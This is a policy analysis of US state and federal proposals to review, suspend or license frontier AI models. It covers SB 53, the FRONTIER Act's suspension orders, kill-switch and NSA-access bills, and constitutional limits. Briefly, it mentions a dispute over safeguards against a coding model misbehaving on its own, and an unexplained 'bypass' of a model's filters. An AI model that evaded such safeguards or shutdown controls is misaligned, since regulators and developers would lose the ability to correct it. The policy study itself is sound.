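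The law also may not cover the Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that critics read. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and a footnote says that the company meets requirements such as SB 53's in "separate compliance frameworks". Its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework next to the policy. The duty to comply probably applies to that framework, so Anthropic could break a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking this part of the law. Keeping two documents is reasonable for a company that wants to promise more than the law demands, but it also means that the more ambitious promises may have no legal force.

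The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum for one violation in California is about a thousandth of 1% of the $81bn that Anthropic raised in its listing. A developer that would lose more than $1m by delaying a model has little financial reason to keep a promise that requires the delay, although it could lose customers if it were publicly found to have broken the law.

In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, that it had no evidence that this one could,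 and that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI's framework meant, and OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by rewriting it. A regulator applying its own standard would have had to judge whether the model was safe to release without the safeguards.

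## US federal proposals to review or block AI models

No US federal law requires developers to test an AI model or get permission before releasing it. State laws mainly require disclosure, and the June suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export law. Members of Congress, the White House, Anthropic and campaign groups have since drafted proposals to fill this gap in federal law. The proposals differ most on who could stop a model and whether they could do so before its release.

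### The licensing proposals of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described three building blocks for regulating the most capable models: safety standards written by experts, registration and reporting by developers to a regulator, and a way for the government to make developers comply. Licensing appeared only in the third, as one option alongside giving a regulator enforcement powers, so a government could adopt the standards and reporting without issuing licences.

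In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that put licensing first. The framework, published by Blumenthal's office, called for an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. These are mostly procedures, so a company could in principle qualify without using any filters.

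The framework was also vague about what kind of permission companies would need. Its heading calls for a "licensing regime", but the text would require companies to "register". China's filing rule shows that both the choice of word and how officials apply it can matter a great deal.

Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy before deploying an advanced system. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, welcomed the bill. Most of the 2026 proposals are less strict, since they let developers release models by default and give the government some power to intervene.

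### The August framework and the September accord

President Trump's June executive order called for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and agreed on a framework, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. Because the administration did not publish the framework, outsiders can't check whether officials have such authority in practice.

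Federal oversight of AI models has worried people of very different politics. Five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards in a letter described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. Twenty-eight groups, from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September. They argued that early access gives the government the power to deny a model to the public, and that sharing a rulebook only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers. They accepted that the government might have to keep parts of the rulebook secret.

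Later in September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

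The accord covers controls, which the June directive barely mentioned, but its commitments are voluntary. Each company writes its own standards, the auditors have no deadline, and the accord doesn't require companies to get consent before releasing a model.

### The bills and drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed text so far, on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, says the bill aims to protect the public while giving developers one national standard.

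In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that includes a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026) first reported the bill in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that nobody had published a text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

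Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill, which The News International described in *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. The table also includes Senator Mark Warner's bill, introduced in July, because unlike the others it requires early access for the government.

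| Text | Controls it requires | Whose consent, and when | What the decision depends on | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August framework | None published | None formally | Unpublished | None published |
| September accord | Those in each company's own standards | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Security for model weights, and whatever else the developer's framework promises | None before release; the commerce secretary can suspend a model at any stage | Imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court |
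| Senate draft | Design meant to prevent catastrophic risk | None by default; the government could block certain models | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Federal court |
| Warner's bill | None | None, but the National Security Agency (NSA) gets access 21 days before release | Not applicable | Developer can contest registration |
| Anthropic's draft | None reported; outside evaluators could assess developers | None before release; a federal judge can suspend a model if Commerce asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1bn in damage | A judge decides from the start |
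| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testing, which is not itself a control | Testing must come before use or release; the most dangerous systems are banned | Summary gives no test | Summary gives none |

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also produced a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In reply, Londoño (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law would help only if it overrode state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some of those state laws.

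Few of these texts name a particular technical control, but a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, does. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office, developers of the most advanced systems would have to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action, a form of recall power that would be of little use if developers lacked that ability.

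Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban avoids arguments about who gives consent, but it must define what it forbids. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises the same problem with proposals to pause AI systems that improve themselves, asking whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count.

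### How the FRONTIER Act would stop a model

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Every covered developer would have to publish a report with each new model. Those with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI spending over three years would also have to write and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. Unlike SB 53, the bill would have a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a vague framework would not satisfy it.

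The largest developers, with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of AI spending, must also hire a licensed *independent verification organisation*, though they do not need a licence themselves. The organisation judges whether the developer's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

If the commerce secretary thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the procedure is as follows:

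1. The secretary issues a provisional order suspending or restricting the model. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner.
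4. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must replace the provisional order with a final one, backed by written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
5. The developer can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Under the bill, every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. Officials published no such conditions when they suspended Fable 5. The bill would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Defying an order could cost $10m per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office.

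The safeguards are weaker in the first weeks. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode without any court reviewing the evidence. The secretary would also decide the outcome of the hearing on their own order, though a hearing officer could conduct it. Congress would get a copy of a provisional order within three days, but only final orders, renewals and rescissions would have to be published, so the public might hear of a provisional order only from the developer.

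Amazon's bypass also probably would not have met the bill's test. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of property damage, from a single incident. For weapons, the model must provide help that is "not publicly available". Anthropic would have argued that weaker models gave the same help. But a separate exclusion for information available elsewhere does not count general-purpose AI models as sources, so a court might have to decide whether help from a rival chatbot is publicly available.

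### Who decides that a model is safe enough

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer still decides whether to go ahead with an ordinary release. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objects that companies with a strong incentive to release would weigh the costs and benefits themselves, but credits the bill with letting the government halt deployment afterwards. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but it can't stop the release.

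The benefit test is hard for anyone to apply because the result can depend on differences in risk that no current test can detect. As an invented example, suppose a model would bring $6bn of benefits but might cause a $500bn disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, since the expected harm is $5bn, but fails if the chance is 2%, since the expected harm is then $10bn. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, similarly objects that OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law relies on evaluation methods that do not exist yet.

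Verifiers also have money at stake. Lorica, who is generally wary of new AI regulation, compares private testers to the credit rating agencies that were paid by banks and gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. Anthropic's draft lets developers pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again.

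The FRONTIER Act tries to manage this by revoking the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to have inadequate precautions. But it also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Rogers found that medical devices apparently became safer when their makers lost a legal defence, which is a reason for some caution about this protection. Supporters can reply that no insurer would cover a small testing firm against a billion-dollar disaster, so without the protection there might be no verifiers.

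ARI also objects that the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting as soon as it passed, while the market for verifiers could take years to develop.

### Access without approval

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the bill requires neither government approval nor fixes for problems the testers find. A developer could therefore release the model after the 21 days even if the NSA objected.

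Under the penalty clause, a developer that skips the access requirement could come close to needing the NSA's consent. It pays at least $100,000 for each day its model is on the market without the NSA's "voluntary security guidance". The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so the fine could keep growing until the NSA acts. The bill does allow the developer seven days to correct the violation by withdrawing the model and handing over access. The minimum fine, $36.5m over a full year, would matter little to the largest companies.

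The bill would also let operators of power grids, banks and similar services, and the firms that supply their software, test a new model against their own systems in a secure environment before its public release, so that they can prepare their defenses. However, each copy of the weights held outside the company is another copy someone could steal.

### Arguments over prior approval

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, argues that pre-approval would add delay and politics without adding safety. In June, officials restricted two companies' models without publishing any criteria, which supports the claim about politics. How much delay review adds depends on the rule. A fixed 21-day period can overlap with testing the developer would do anyway, but developers can't plan for a wait with no deadline, as in China.

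It is less clear whether review improves safety. Evidence from medical devices suggests that strict review can keep out faulty products when reviewers know what to test. AI testers can check whether a particular filter is easy to bypass, so reviewing safeguards could be useful now. But they can't yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the think tank's scepticism is reasonable on that question.

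In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer many defences spread across society to a single point of control. If safety depends on controlling a few models, one theft or foreign release gets past the only barrier. Patched software, email filters and checks on orders for synthetic DNA work whichever model an attacker uses. This argument fits the Fable 5 episode well because, according to Anthropic, an attacker could have got the same help from several other models.

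The weakness of this approach is that thousands of organisations control those defences and many will be slow to improve them, while a review of frontier models involves only a handful of companies. Defenders can also do little against some attacks, such as the release of an engineered virus, once they begin. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore stronger for hacking and fraud than for biological weapons.

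Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that dangerous abilities tend to appear first in one or two expensive models and later become cheap and widely available, and that the interval should be used to build defences. If that interval is nine months, a 21-day review gives defenders at most three more weeks, and less if rivals keep catching up during the review. Review would then be useful mainly because defenders can act on the warning. This argument supports Warner's test environment more than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, although an order could protect people whose defences were not ready.

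Supporters of prior review reply that nobody can count on companies to keep voluntary controls when competitors drop theirs. Anthropic gave almost exactly that reason when it removed its promise to pause. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

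Competition is a good argument for making controls compulsory, since a rule that binds every rival removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. It is less clearly an argument for prior approval, because a self-certified standard with large fines would bind rivals too. The best additional reason to require approval first is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified versions and models trained on the original's answers, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It doesn't bind an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights. If a permission requirement is justified anywhere, it is most likely for publishing the weights of the most capable models.

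The Center for American Progress objects mainly to permission requirements that are secret and have no basis in law, and it wants Congress to write a statute. Officials can justify keeping particular test questions secret, because publishing the tests for hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. That doesn't justify hiding the threshold for blocking a model or the procedure for appealing. Tax authorities similarly publish tax rates without revealing whom they will audit.

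### Constitutional limits

A president's authority to license AI models without a new statute is uncertain. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Courts usually give presidents more room on national security, so the June directive might have survived a legal challenge. A permanent licensing system built on export law would be more vulnerable to one, which gives the administration a practical reason to want a statute as well.

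The Fifth Amendment generally requires notice and a hearing before the government deprives a company of its property. In an emergency, the government can act first if a hearing follows promptly. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, and it allows constitutional claims in court even while a provisional order is in force.

The First Amendment is the least settled limit on these proposals. Courts are most suspicious of *prior restraints*, rules that make people get official permission before they speak or publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring export licences for encryption source code was a prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but that the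 government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses. It is unclear how either ruling applies to model weights, which are numbers that few people could read as an argument. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a Florida federal judge declined to hold that they do at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies.

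If licensing models is a prior restraint, the procedure matters. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that the censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before the court rules must be brief, and that the court must rule quickly. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting these requirements, because Commerce would need a judge's order to suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer has to sue, and it must wait for a final order unless it is bringing a constitutional claim.

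Permit rules that don't depend on content face an easier test. In a 2002 case about events in Chicago's parks, the Court required only adequate standards and a real chance of court review. A rule about whether a model can write working attack software might qualify for this test, but a US version of China's question bank, which tests what a chatbot says about politics, almost certainly would not. If the August framework became compulsory, it would have trouble passing even the easier test, because nobody outside the process knows its standards.

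A safety rule probably raises fewer free speech problems when a developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access to it, because this looks much like any other business offering a service. Publishing weights looks more like publishing the source code in *Bernstein*. The constitutional objection to a licence is therefore likely to be strongest for open releases, where the safety case for requiring permission is also strongest.
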